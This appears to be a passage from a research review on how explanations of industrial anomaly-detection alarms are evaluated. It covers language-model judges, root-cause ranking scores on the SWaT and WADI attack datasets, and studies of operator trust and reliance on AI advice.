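None of these scores works directly on a written diagnosis. Researchers increasingly give the text to a language model and have it assign marks.

Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska (2026), in *From Plots to Words*, tested a system that answers questions about forecasts of demand on a large computing cluster. Three versions of the system each answered 30 questions, and the language model GPT-5.4 marked the answers. The version with only the forecast numbers scored 2.69 overall. The version that also had graphs scored 3.29, and the version with SHAP values and estimates of uncertainty as well scored 3.56. The researchers present the increase from 2.69 to 3.56 as a 32% improvement.

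The comparison has several weaknesses. The first version used a smaller language model than the other two, so some of the gain may come from the larger model rather than the explanations. The largest gain was in "model awareness", which rose from 1.63 to 4.37 out of 5. But the researchers had instructed the third version to refer to the model's behaviour, and the judge gave marks for doing so. The judge received the question, the answer and a description of the system, but not the SHAP values, so it couldn't check whether the answer reported them correctly.

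The judge also flagged unsupported or unrealistic claims in nearly every answer, including 90% of those from the best version. Either most of the explanations contained invented material or the judge's flag was unreliable, and an operator can't rely on the overall score in either case. Keleşoğlu and colleagues say that their judge is an early-stage proxy that can't replace human assessment.

Fluent writing can mislead a language model judge. *O-VAD* (2026) compared explanations of anomalies in ten industrial videos. The judge favoured one system's polished explanations even when that system had reached the wrong verdict, while human experts marked such explanations down. Ten videos is a small sample, but this error would be especially serious in a control room, where a confident explanation of the wrong fault could send an operator to the wrong pump.

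Other studies are more encouraging. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports a test in which two of its authors and a language model rated 30 explanations of attacks from 1 to 5. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the humans' consensus was 0.575, while the humans' agreement with each other was only 0.409. The model did well by comparison, but the low agreement between the humans also means that their consensus was not a very reliable standard.

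*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared how language models and people judged explanations of software failures. They agreed closely on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action, but less on whether it was brief enough, which the people themselves found hard to judge.

A language model judge's verdict also depends on the question it is asked. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied 141,750 language-model explanations of refused requests, such as applications for public housing. One family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. An explanation that mentioned only the assets was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again. Language model judges asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation. When asked whether acting on the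 explanation would work, a strong judge could identify the failures.

The same problem arises when a plant alarm has two independent faults, either of which can trigger it. An explanation that names one faulty sensor is correct, but replacing that sensor won't clear the alarm. A judge should therefore assess whether the proposed repair would clear the alarm, or, where possible, the repair should be tested with a simulator or the detector itself instead.

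Checking claims one at a time is another way to make judging stricter, but vague explanations can still score well. *AnomalyJev* (2026) scores image explanations separately for faithfulness (here, whether their claims are accurate) and completeness. It reports that an explanation consisting only of a verdict would rank first or second on faithfulness for every model it tested. In a plant, "there is a problem in stage 1" is less likely to be contradicted than "the level sensor is frozen", but it is much less useful.

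Before relying on a judge, an evaluator could replace the name of the faulty sensor in some correct explanations with the name of another sensor, then count how often the scores fall. If they don't fall, the judge is probably scoring the quality of the writing rather than the accuracy of the explanation.

### How practitioners read the scores

People still have to interpret the scores from these tests. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations. Those in industry said they almost always defaulted to automated judges for open-ended text because human grading takes too long. One participant said that making sense of the score was the most important issue. Another trusted a score if it matched their own judgment, which is understandable but would favour scores that reward plausible explanations.

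Hossain and colleagues then built ExCritique, a tool that displays three automatic scores and the evidence behind them. The task was to answer questions about photographs, so the results apply to industrial plants only by analogy. The scores measure whether the image supports the explanation's claims, whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, and whether it mentions the relevant things in the picture.

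A single score isn't enough to judge an explanation. In one example, a model said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer was that they compete. Its explanation scored a perfect 1.00 for mentioning the relevant things because it named both animals, but only 0.33 for support from the image and 0.48 for favouring the chosen answer. Feature alignment has the same weakness, since it gives credit for naming the expected items whatever the explanation says about them.

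A low score can be misleading too. In another case, the model misidentified a black shirt as white, and its explanation scored 0.001 for favouring the model's answer. The explanation was bad, but the scoring procedure had hidden the colour words before scoring, which removed most of the evidence needed to judge it.

Sixteen people, 12 of them PhD students, tried ExCritique and a spreadsheet-like display of the same information for ten minutes each. On average, they found 2.44 possible problems using ExCritique and 1.69 using the spreadsheet. They looked at about the same number of examples with both tools, and their trust in the scores did not differ significantly. The evidence is modest because nobody checked whether the reported problems were real.

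Participants used the evidence to criticize the scores as well as the explanations. Several noticed that the scoring procedure had picked out irrelevant objects or checked uninformative claims. A similar display for a plant detector could show the score next to the states created during a deletion test. A process engineer who saw normal flow through a pump that was turned down would know at once not to trust that part of the result.

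## Testing whether explanations find the attacked component

Evaluators can use the attack logs from SWaT and WADI to test root-cause accuracy directly. They run the detector on the recording, compute an explanation when it raises an alarm, and check where the attacked component ranks. Unlike a deletion test, this needs no replacement values, but a bad result could still come from the detector rather than the explanation method.

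### Two ways to score a ranking

Suppose a test contains $N$ attacks on a plant with $d$ components, and an explanation puts the attacked component of attack $i$ in place $r_i$. The two usual scores are

$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i \le k], \qquad \text{AvgRank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{d}$$

Top-$k$ accuracy is the share of attacks in which the attacked component ranks among the first $k$. AvgRank is the attacked component's average rank divided by the number of components, so lower is better.

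For example, in four attacks on a plant with 50 components, one method might rank the attacked components 1st, 2nd, 5th and 40th. Its top-1 accuracy would be 25%, its top-5 accuracy would be 75%, and its AvgRank would be 48/200, or 0.24. Another method might rank them 8th, 9th, 10th and 11th. Its AvgRank would be better, at 0.19, but an operator who read only the first five names would never see the attacked component. A random ranking would have a top-5 accuracy of 10% and an AvgRank of about 0.51.

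### The 2024 benchmark

Evidence was limited before 2024. One study had reported success on eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another had used only two attacks. In their 2024 benchmark, Fung and colleagues used 32 attacks on SWaT and 15 on WADI. Some attacks tampered with several components at once, and the researchers scored each manipulation separately, for a total of 67 manipulations.

They added 89 manipulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. In each one, they shifted the value of a single sensor or actuator by two, three or five standard deviations and let the plant respond.

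The researchers tested five detectors. AR predicts each channel from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far each channel's recent pattern departs from its normal one. The other three are small neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict all the channels together. The eight attribution methods were counterfactual replacement, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and four gradient-based methods. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best in an artificial test with one altered input, so they tested those three on the attacks.

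The baseline was the ranking by raw prediction error. At the moment of the first alarm it gave these results:

| Detector | Detected, of 156 | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

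Even with the best detector, the attacked component ranked first in only 39% of cases. These figures exclude the manipulations that a detector missed. The CNN both raised an alarm and ranked the right component first for 40 of the 156 manipulations (26%).

Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. If attackers tamper with two components at once, only one can rank first. The 156 manipulations belong to 136 attacks, so even a perfect method could score at most 87%.

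The two statistical detectors raised the most alarms that coincided with attacks but gave the worst rankings. Fung and colleagues suggest that this is because they model each channel separately. When a false level reading makes the controller stop a pump, a detector that models the pump alone registers the stop as abnormal. A network that takes all the channels as input can learn that the pump normally stops when the level reads high.

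The CNN has the best top-1 accuracy and the GRU has the best AvgRank. But the GRU detected the fewest manipulations, and those may have been the easier ones, so we can't tell from the table which detector is easiest to explain.

### The effect of detection timing

At the moment of detection, raw error had a better AvgRank than the more sophisticated explanations (the saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA) on all three networks. With the CNN, for instance, raw error scored 0.187 and the others scored between 0.224 and 0.257, where lower is better.

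The reason is the detector's window of 50 past readings. Raw error compares the newest reading with its prediction, so it can reflect a false reading immediately. The other methods divide responsibility among the readings in the window. If the alarm sounds five steps into an attack, 45 of the 50 readings are still normal, so these methods have little to find. If it sounds much later, the rest of the plant has reacted and many readings look abnormal.

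About half of the CNN's alarms came within the first 50 steps. Its AvgRank depended heavily on the delay:

| Steps from attack to alarm | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

The top left figure is odd because a false reading that triggers an immediate alarm should have one of the largest errors, so raw error should do well. This may be because some of the early alarms were coincidences. The benchmark counts any alarm during an attack as a detection, even if a drifting sensor caused it, and no explanation of such an alarm could correctly identify the attacked component. Comparing the alarm rate during attacks with the rate just before them would show how common such coincidences are.

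To separate the effect of timing from that of the explanation method, Fung and colleagues recomputed the explanations using a window of the first 50 readings of the attack. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 on the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 on the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 on the LSTM. In a plant with 51 components, the CNN's improvement would move the attacked component from about 12th or 13th place to 6th. Raw error's AvgRank improved slightly on the CNN and worsened slightly on the other two models.

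An operator can't align the window this way, because only the attack log gives the starting time. Waiting for the window to fill may work about as well. When the researchers dropped the alarms from the first 50 steps, LEMNA scored 0.101 on the CNN without any alignment, although on a different set of attacks. At one reading a second, the window fills in less than a minute, which is an acceptable delay if a tank takes ten minutes to overflow.

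In sample results for one SWaT attack, the attacked component's rank depended on when it was measured. Raw error ranked it third at the alarm but around 14th on average over 150 time steps. The saliency map ranked it 15th at the alarm but between first and second on average. An evaluation that reports rankings from a single moment could therefore favour either method, depending on the moment chosen.

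The aligned window also helped with attacks that the detector had missed. On the CNN, raw error did much worse on these than on detected attacks (0.334 against 0.164), as expected when no error was large enough to raise an alarm. LEMNA did about equally well on both (0.106 and 0.112). An engineer could therefore run LEMNA on recordings of an incident that raised no alarm, provided that other evidence showed roughly when the incident began.

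### Which attacks are hardest to explain

On/off actuators were the hardest components to identify. With aligned windows, the CNN gave these AvgRanks:

| Attacked component | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| Continuous actuator | 0.306 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| On/off actuator | 0.330 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

Raw error does badly on both kinds of actuator, probably because when a pump has been running, the network predicts that it will keep running. After the first few moments, the pump's own error is small, while the flows and levels it disturbs still have large errors. The other three methods can trace those errors back to the actuator. They fail on the on/off type, and Fung and colleagues believe this is because the methods treat its states as ordinary numbers.

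The comparison is partly between datasets, since the continuous actuators probably come mostly from the simulated chemical plant. But it matters for SWaT, where Zhou and colleagues class 19 of the 36 attacks as tampering with actuator values, so a method that is good at finding manipulated sensors can still have a low average there.

Small manipulations were harder to attribute than large ones for every method. Operators most need help with the small ones, because a reading 30 standard deviations from normal is obvious on a trend line. Attacks on several components were also harder for LEMNA, whose AvgRank on the CNN was 0.070 for single manipulations and 0.252 for multiple ones. The effects of multiple manipulations overlap, and the method has to separate them.

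Gradual changes gave the worst results. In a further experiment on the simulated plant, the researchers moved sensors slowly to the false value instead of jumping to it, and compared five cases that all three networks detected. With the CNN, the average delay before the alarm grew from 200 to 1,232 seconds, and LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 to 0.551, which is no better than chance. The AvgRank for raw error rose less, from 0.075 to 0.147. By the time of the alarm, the plant had been reacting for about 20 minutes and the window no longer contained a sudden change. Five cases is a small sample, but the result is worrying because ageing sensors also drift slowly.

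### Combining the methods

Raw error works best on sensors and soon after the start of an attack, while saliency maps and LEMNA do better on continuous actuators and with a full window. Fung and colleagues therefore added the normalized scores together, giving the two attribution methods extra weight for actuators:

$$a_j = \begin{cases} e_j + g_j + l_j & \text{if } j \text{ is a sensor}\\ e_j + \beta\,(g_j + l_j) & \text{if } j \text{ is an actuator}\end{cases}$$

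Here $e_j$, $g_j$ and $l_j$ are the scores from raw error, the saliency map and LEMNA. The ensemble had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most time steps, whether the researchers started from the attack or from the alarm. It did best with $\beta = 2.5$ and an explanation computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

Averaging helps because the methods tend to fail in different situations, so a component that two of them rank highly can still rank highly overall if the third scores it poorly. The researchers chose $\beta$ using the same attacks they report results on, so the advantage may be smaller in another plant. However, values between 1.5 and 3.25 worked best on all three datasets, which suggests that the exact choice isn't critical.

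### How useful is an imperfect list?

Alongside the benchmark, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners recruited by email and LinkedIn. The participants saw a sample list of suspect components from a 34-component version of SWaT and rated how useful such a list would be in an attack, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The researchers varied the length of the list and the error rate, meaning how often the list would omit the attacked component.

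| Components shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | | | 2.43 (0%) |

The high error rates are roughly those of raw error with the LSTM on SWaT, and the medium ones are roughly those of the best ensemble. Based on these ratings, the ensemble would be moderately useful if it showed 20 components and less useful if it showed fewer. Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would prefer to see 10 to 20 components.

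The ratings show more clearly that participants preferred low error rates than that they preferred long lists. The longer lists came with lower error rates, so the two preferences are hard to separate. When error rates are equal, length seems to help little. At an error rate of 10%, participants rated a list of five components 4.14 and a list of 20 only 3.14. They may have preferred the shorter list, or they may have judged each error rate against the others offered for the same length, since 10% was the lowest rate for five components but the middle one for 20.

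With seven participants, a one-point change in one person's rating moves the average by 0.14. Most participants worked in security, engineering or consulting, and would have more time to study 20 components than a control-room operator with 18 seconds for an alarm. One participant, who wanted a balance, thought that a list of at most ten components with few errors would often be best, depending on how much testing it takes to find the component responsible. The survey is a reasonable guide to what to test next, but it didn't measure whether anyone could use such a list to find a fault.

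### Comparing an attack with similar normal moments

In their conditional-attribution study, Mishra and colleagues judge a sensor by replacing its readings with readings from normal moments when the rest of the plant looked similar. A window of 50 readings from 51 channels has 2,550 values, and distances between lists this long are unreliable because irrelevant fluctuations hide the similarities. The method therefore compresses each window first. One version uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that reduces each window to eight numbers. Another uses UMAP, which reduces each window to ten numbers and is designed to keep similar windows close together. The software then finds the three nearest normal windows, substitutes the sensor's readings from each, and averages the resulting falls in the anomaly score.

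The main measure is top-3 recall, the share of attacked components that appear among the first three an explanation lists, averaged over attacks. If attackers tamper with two sensors and only one is in the top three, that attack scores 0.5. On SWaT, the autoencoder version scored 0.537 and the UMAP version 0.481. ShaTS, which groups readings by device, scored 0.393, and AERCA, which uses causal discovery, scored 0.290.

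The autoencoder version beat ShaTS with all five detectors tested, so its advantage probably isn't due to a lucky choice of detector. But the comparison leaves out ranking by raw error, which did better at the time of the alarm than the adapted methods in the 2024 benchmark. General-purpose SHAP, one of the included baselines, also looks suspiciously weak. It scored 0.055, while picking three of 51 components at random would find a single attacked one about 6% of the time.

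The results for individual attacks are more informative than the average. For the autoencoder version, they divide as follows:

| Result for the attacked components | Attacks |
|---|---|
| All among the first three | 17 |
| Some among the first three | 5 |
| None among the first three | 14 |

At least seven of the 14 failures involved a valve or a pump, so on/off actuators remain difficult for the method to identify. It did find some, including the pumps P101 and P102 when each was attacked alone. The chemical sensor AIT504 received 92.5% of the total attribution in one attack on it, but only about 1% in another, where it ranked outside the top five. The size of the falsification may explain the difference, given how much size mattered in the 2024 benchmark.

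An explanation can correctly list the attacked component but give it little weight. In the first attack, the valve MV101 was among the first three components listed but had only 14.5% of the attribution, so an operator had little reason to choose it over the others. Mishra and colleagues measure this with a confidence-weighted score, which adds up the attribution shares of the correctly listed components and divides by the number of attacked ones. The autoencoder version scored 0.245 and ShaTS scored 0.122. The published figures don't quite fit the formula. Attack 38 falsified two sensors, so its score can't exceed 0.5, but the paper gives 0.688.

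Another of their measures concerns time. $E$ is high if an attacked component enters the list early, and $A$ is the share of the attack during which at least one stays on it:

$$E = \max\Bigl(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{delay}}{\text{duration}}\Bigr), \qquad \text{TemporalHM} = \frac{2EA}{E+A}$$

If a ten-minute attack first shows the right sensor after two minutes and lists it for six minutes in total, then $E=0.8$, $A=0.6$ and the combined score is 0.69. This addition is useful because a name that flickers on and off the screen is hard to act on. With three components listed, both conditional versions scored about 0.50 on SWaT, and ShaTS scored 0.42.

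Shorter windows gave better top-3 recall, at 0.592 for five readings and 0.287 for 500. Computing an explanation took about 22 seconds on a powerful graphics card, which is too slow for an operator to use during a peak in alarms.

The researchers also tried the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers agreed with its explanations for nearly all the anomalies they reviewed, but the paper doesn't report how many they reviewed, and their agreement is partly evidence that the explanations were plausible rather than correct. The researchers then inserted artificial faults, such as spikes, drifts and dropouts, into the furnace data, and the method found the altered sensors. This is easier than finding a real fault, because changing a recording doesn't make the furnace react, so the other sensors' readings stay the same.

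### Missing from the list, or too low on it?

A low top-$k$ score can mean that the attacked component was missing from the list of candidates, or that it was on the list but ranked too low. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) measure these two failures separately. If a list of 15 candidates includes the attacked component in 64% of cases, and a second step ranks it first in half of those, top-1 accuracy is 32%, and improving the second step alone could raise it to at most 64%.

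In tests on SWaT, WADI and a building's heating and ventilation system, a list of the 15 channels with the largest upward deviations included the true cause in only 35% to 64% of cases. The same approach found the cause in 98% to 100% of cases on benchmarks of cloud software failures, where a fault pushes the failing service's own measurements far above normal. In a plant, a closed valve reads "closed", which may be an ordinary value, and only the flow and the level reveal the problem.

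Muhammad and colleagues improved the list by also looking for the earliest abnormal channels and for actuators that had changed state, which raised the range to 63–67%. A language model then reordered the candidates. The combination matched or beat the best baseline's top-1 accuracy on every benchmark, with gains of up to 12 percentage points. When the researchers made sure the true cause was on the list and gave the model a short description of the system, its lead was 7 to 18 points.

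This suggests that knowledge of the plant is most useful for choosing among candidates. It helps less when the cause isn't on the list, which still happened in about a third of cases. Methods that learned a causal graph from the data never clearly beat the best simple statistics on the industrial benchmarks, even with several days of normal data.

### Scores that cannot be compared

Two other studies look comparable to these but measure different things. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, extend LIME's straight-line approximation with a term for every pair of readings:

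$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j$$

With 51 channels there are 1,275 pairs, too many to estimate a weight for each separately. The method gives each channel a list of ten numbers, $v_i$, and calculates each pair's weight from the two lists. Its top-1 accuracy on SWaT, averaged over the 50 steps after the alarm, was about 7%, compared with about 6% for SHAP and LEMNA. On attacks that targeted several components, it scored 25% and the other two scored 10% each. But the detector caught only eight such attacks, so the lead comes from only a handful of components.

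In the same study, SHAP had a top-1 accuracy of 71% on single-component attacks in WADI. This was more than ten times its accuracy on SWaT, although the researchers used the same type of detector and the same timing, so an average over the two plants would not reflect SHAP's accuracy on either one.

In *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026) present a detector that predicts each channel mainly from the earlier readings that a causal-discovery algorithm identifies as its likely causes. The more accurate of its two methods for explaining an alarm is a form of subtractive replacement, which ranks the variables. If annotators marked two variables as anomalous, the test counts how many of them are among the first two in the ranking. The method recovered 60% of the marked variables on one server dataset, compared with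 54% for the best earlier detector, and 57% on another, compared with 50%.

These figures come from computer servers. The researchers also used SWaT, but only to test detection, because they treat it as having no labels for individual components. Their hit rates therefore provide no evidence about water plants. The server labels also mark the variables that looked abnormal, which may include the effects of a fault as well as its cause, so an explanation could match the labels without finding the cause.

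| Study | Data | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | SWaT, WADI and a simulated chemical plant | Detected manipulations ranked first by raw error at the alarm | 8% to 39% |
| Avdalović and colleagues | SWaT | Attacked component ranked first, averaged over 50 steps after the alarm | 0% to 7% |
| Franco de la Peña and colleagues | SWaT, with attacks in the training data | Detected attacks with an attacked device ranked first | 14 of 21 |
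| Mishra and colleagues | SWaT, 36 attacks | Share of attacked components among the first three | 0.54 |
| Khosravinia and colleagues | Two sets of server data | Marked variables recovered in a list of the same length | 57% and 60% |

Ranking these studies by their results would be misleading. The developers of ShaTS report that it put an attacked device first in two thirds of the detected attacks. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, its top-3 recall was only 0.393, although placing a device in the top three is easier than placing it first. The two studies used different detectors, training data and sets of attacks. Comparisons are only safe within one study, where every method explains the same alarms.

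### Limits of the answer key

Nearly all the evidence from real equipment comes from SWaT and WADI. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) generated more than 110,000 attack patterns from SWaT's 36 attacks by combining two to 14 components. Many of these combinations may make little physical sense, but their number indicates how few of the possible attacks the SWaT recording covers. According to Fung and colleagues, most attacks in the public datasets hold a component at a constant, extreme value, which is the easiest kind of attack to attribute.

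*Position* (2024), a critique of research on time-series anomaly detection, argues that SWaT is too flawed to remain a benchmark, based partly on a personal communication from the data-mining researcher Eamonn Keogh. The paper still reports results on it. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) says that SWaT and WADI share the faults of such datasets, including unrealistically frequent anomalies and uncertain labels. The uncertain labels are the more serious problem for testing explanations, because an error in the labelled start time shifts the window that a method has to explain. Dropping SWaT would leave very little to test on, so it seems better to keep it as one test among several and publish the result for each attack.

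Some attacks target a component that the dataset doesn't record. Muhammad and colleagues point out that the SWaT recording doesn't include the valve MV504, the target of attack 4. Attack 13 on WADI has the same problem. No explanation can identify a missing channel, so every method fails on these attacks. Franco de la Peña and colleagues assess attack 4 more fairly by also scoring whether the explanation identifies the right stage of the plant. ShaTS gave the most weight to stage 5, where the valve is, while ordinary SHAP pointed to stage 1.

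When an attack involves several components, an evaluator can give credit for finding any one of them, for the share found, or only for finding all of them. Attack 30 involved the pump P101, the valve MV201 and the level sensor LIT101. The first five components listed by the autoencoder version of the conditional method included the pump and the valve but not the sensor, for a score of 0.667. An operator who corrected those two and kept trusting the false level reading could still have an accident. For safety, it may be more useful to report the share of attacks in which the list includes every attacked component.

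The log also doesn't identify the source of false alarms, so these tests usually leave them out. Evaluators could have a process engineer trace a sample of false alarms to their sources, such as a drifting sensor or a harmless change, and use the results as an answer key.

Finally, the labels include only the components that were attacked, but an operator has to deal with others as well. In the SWaT overflow that *From Graphs to Gradients* analyses, components in several stages were affected by the time the tank overflowed. The correct answer in the log is the falsified level sensor. The operator also has to stop the inflow pump and check the stages downstream, yet an explanation that listed the pump first would count as an error. Top-$k$ accuracy does not distinguish that error from naming an unrelated pump. Process engineers could create a second answer key listing the components that need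 action in each attack, so that evaluators could score the diagnosis and the response separately.

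## Experiments on operators' understanding, trust and reliance

Whether an explanation helps or harms depends on the operator as well as on its accuracy, because operators can misread an explanation that names the right component or notice when one names the wrong component. Few experiments on this have taken place in control rooms, so much of the evidence comes from factory inspection, medicine and loan applications, and applies to plant operators only by analogy.

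### What the experiments measure

The simplest measure is satisfaction, which is how helpful or clear people say an explanation is. In trust questionnaires, people rate the AI itself, for example on whether it is reliable and predictable. Researchers can collect these ratings quickly, but people can give them without making any decisions. For example, the EXPLAIN Project's power plant ratings came from interviews of about 15 minutes with five operators, none of whom had to diagnose an anomaly with the dashboard (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*).

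Self-reported reliance predicts behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between participants' questionnaire scores and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who scored higher also tended to use the AI's explanations more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to score lower. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a language-model conversation in industrial tasks, measured only how much participants said they intended to rely on the AI, not their actual decisions.

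Forward simulatability is a test of understanding. The researcher hides the model's output, shows the explanation, and asks the person to predict the output. To tell whether the explanation helped, the researcher also needs to know how well people predict without it.

Decision accuracy, the share of final judgments that are correct, is the most common objective measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 16 of which used it. But accuracy can stay the same while an AI corrects some of a person's mistakes and causes others.

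### The two reliance ratios

To separate these effects, researchers ask for a judgment before showing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues defined two ratios for this design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions case by case. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong judgments that people corrected after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially right judgments that they kept against wrong advice:

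$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\#(\text{first wrong, AI right, final right})}{\#(\text{first wrong, AI right})}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\#(\text{first right, AI wrong, final right})}{\#(\text{first right, AI wrong})}$$

Suppose an operator decides whether each of 20 alarms is real, and the AI is right about 14 of them:

| First judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | Alarms | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
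| Right | Right | Right | 10 | Neither ratio |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | RAIR, as a success |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 | RAIR, as a failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | RSR, as a success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | RSR, as a failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Neither ratio |

RAIR is 3/4, or 0.75, and RSR is 1/4, or 0.25. The AI's advice corrected three of the operator's mistakes and caused three new ones, so the operator was right about 14 alarms both before and after the advice, and accuracy stayed at 70%.

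*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two other measures often reported with these ratios. The agreement fraction is the share of final judgments that match the AI's, here 18 of 20. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's view, here 6 of 8. Both can be high whether the advice is good or bad.

It is less obvious when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists three possible signs, and the operator in the example shows only the first:

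- People accept advice more often than the AI is right. The operator accepted 90% of the advice, and the AI was right 70% of the time.
- They accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The operator accepted 83% of the wrong advice and 93% of the right advice.
- They give up right judgments for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong judgments for right advice. The operator did both 75% of the time.

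The equal figures in the last item mean that the operator couldn't tell good advice from bad when they disagreed with the AI. Anyone who switches at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad has ratios that add up to 1. A sum above 1 shows some ability to tell good advice from bad, which a good explanation should provide.

Many studies use a simpler measure, the share of all wrong advice that people reject. In the example this share is 1 of 6, because the total includes the two alarms that the operator had misjudged before seeing the advice. The share reflects the outcome for the plant, but it can't show whether the AI changed the operator's mind.

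The ratios have drawbacks too. Asking for a first judgment changes the task, since a control-room operator normally sees the alarm and the explanation together. Committing to an answer may also make people less willing to change it. The ratios also discard most of the data, and in the example each is based on four alarms.

### Satisfaction with empty explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that people largely like any explanation at all, which makes satisfaction a poor measure for comparing explanations. They tested this on chess puzzles with online workers who knew the rules. When a participant made a wrong move in practice, an assistant recommended the best one. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with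 your pawn." All the participants then solved test puzzles without help.

The researchers scored each puzzle by moves and time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

A two-move solution in 40 seconds scores 0.112. The average test score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. The group with empty explanations had done best during practice, but its average fell by 21% without the assistant.

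Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups, and participants did not rate the useful explanations as explaining more than the empty ones. The data therefore only partly support the paper's main claim. They don't show that an explanation raises satisfaction, because people who got none were about as satisfied as the rest. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations were annoying because the screen blurred each time one appeared. The data do show that a satisfaction survey would have missed a difference that the test puzzles revealed.

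Even this result needs some caution, because only about 30 people in each group answered the survey and a modest difference in satisfaction could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the participants had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment did not measure the quality of any explanation method.

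### Fourteen operators and a hidden forecast

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tested forward simulatability with control-room operators. The 14 participants worked in copper mining or paper pulp production and used the dashboards from the EXPLAIN Project's flotation and digester cases. Each dashboard forecast one important quantity, such as the Kappa number, a measure of pulp quality. It also showed a matrix of the weight the model gave each sensor, and trend lines for the sensors. To do the test, the researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operator to point to where the curve would go.

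Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six mining operators used the explanations to make their prediction. (These group sizes don't match the six pulp and eight mining operators the paper lists elsewhere.) The others worked out where the process was heading from the sensors they rely on every day.

The test therefore measured how well most of the operators knew the plant. An experienced operator could predict an accurate forecast without the explanations. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including both correct and incorrect forecasts among the hidden ones. This would help a great deal, because if the model forecast a rise in Kappa but Kappa fell, an operator who predicted a rise probably understood the model, while one who predicted a fall understood the plant. The study also had no group without explanations, and it reports how operators made their predictions but not how many were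 right.

The most useful findings came from a simpler exercise. Before explaining the dashboard, the researchers asked operators to say aloud what they thought it showed. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report the results for the same 14 people:

- Most did not understand the sensor-importance matrix at first glance.
- Those who knew less about AI often took an important sensor to be a cause of the forecast change. Some were confused that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, which makes sense statistically but not as a cause.
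- The mining model also used the day of the month as an input. Operators couldn't see why it was there.
- Some read the bands showing how accurate past forecasts had been as limits within which the process should stay.
- Most thought that the model adjusted the important factors by itself to improve results, and a few thought it was controlling the plant.

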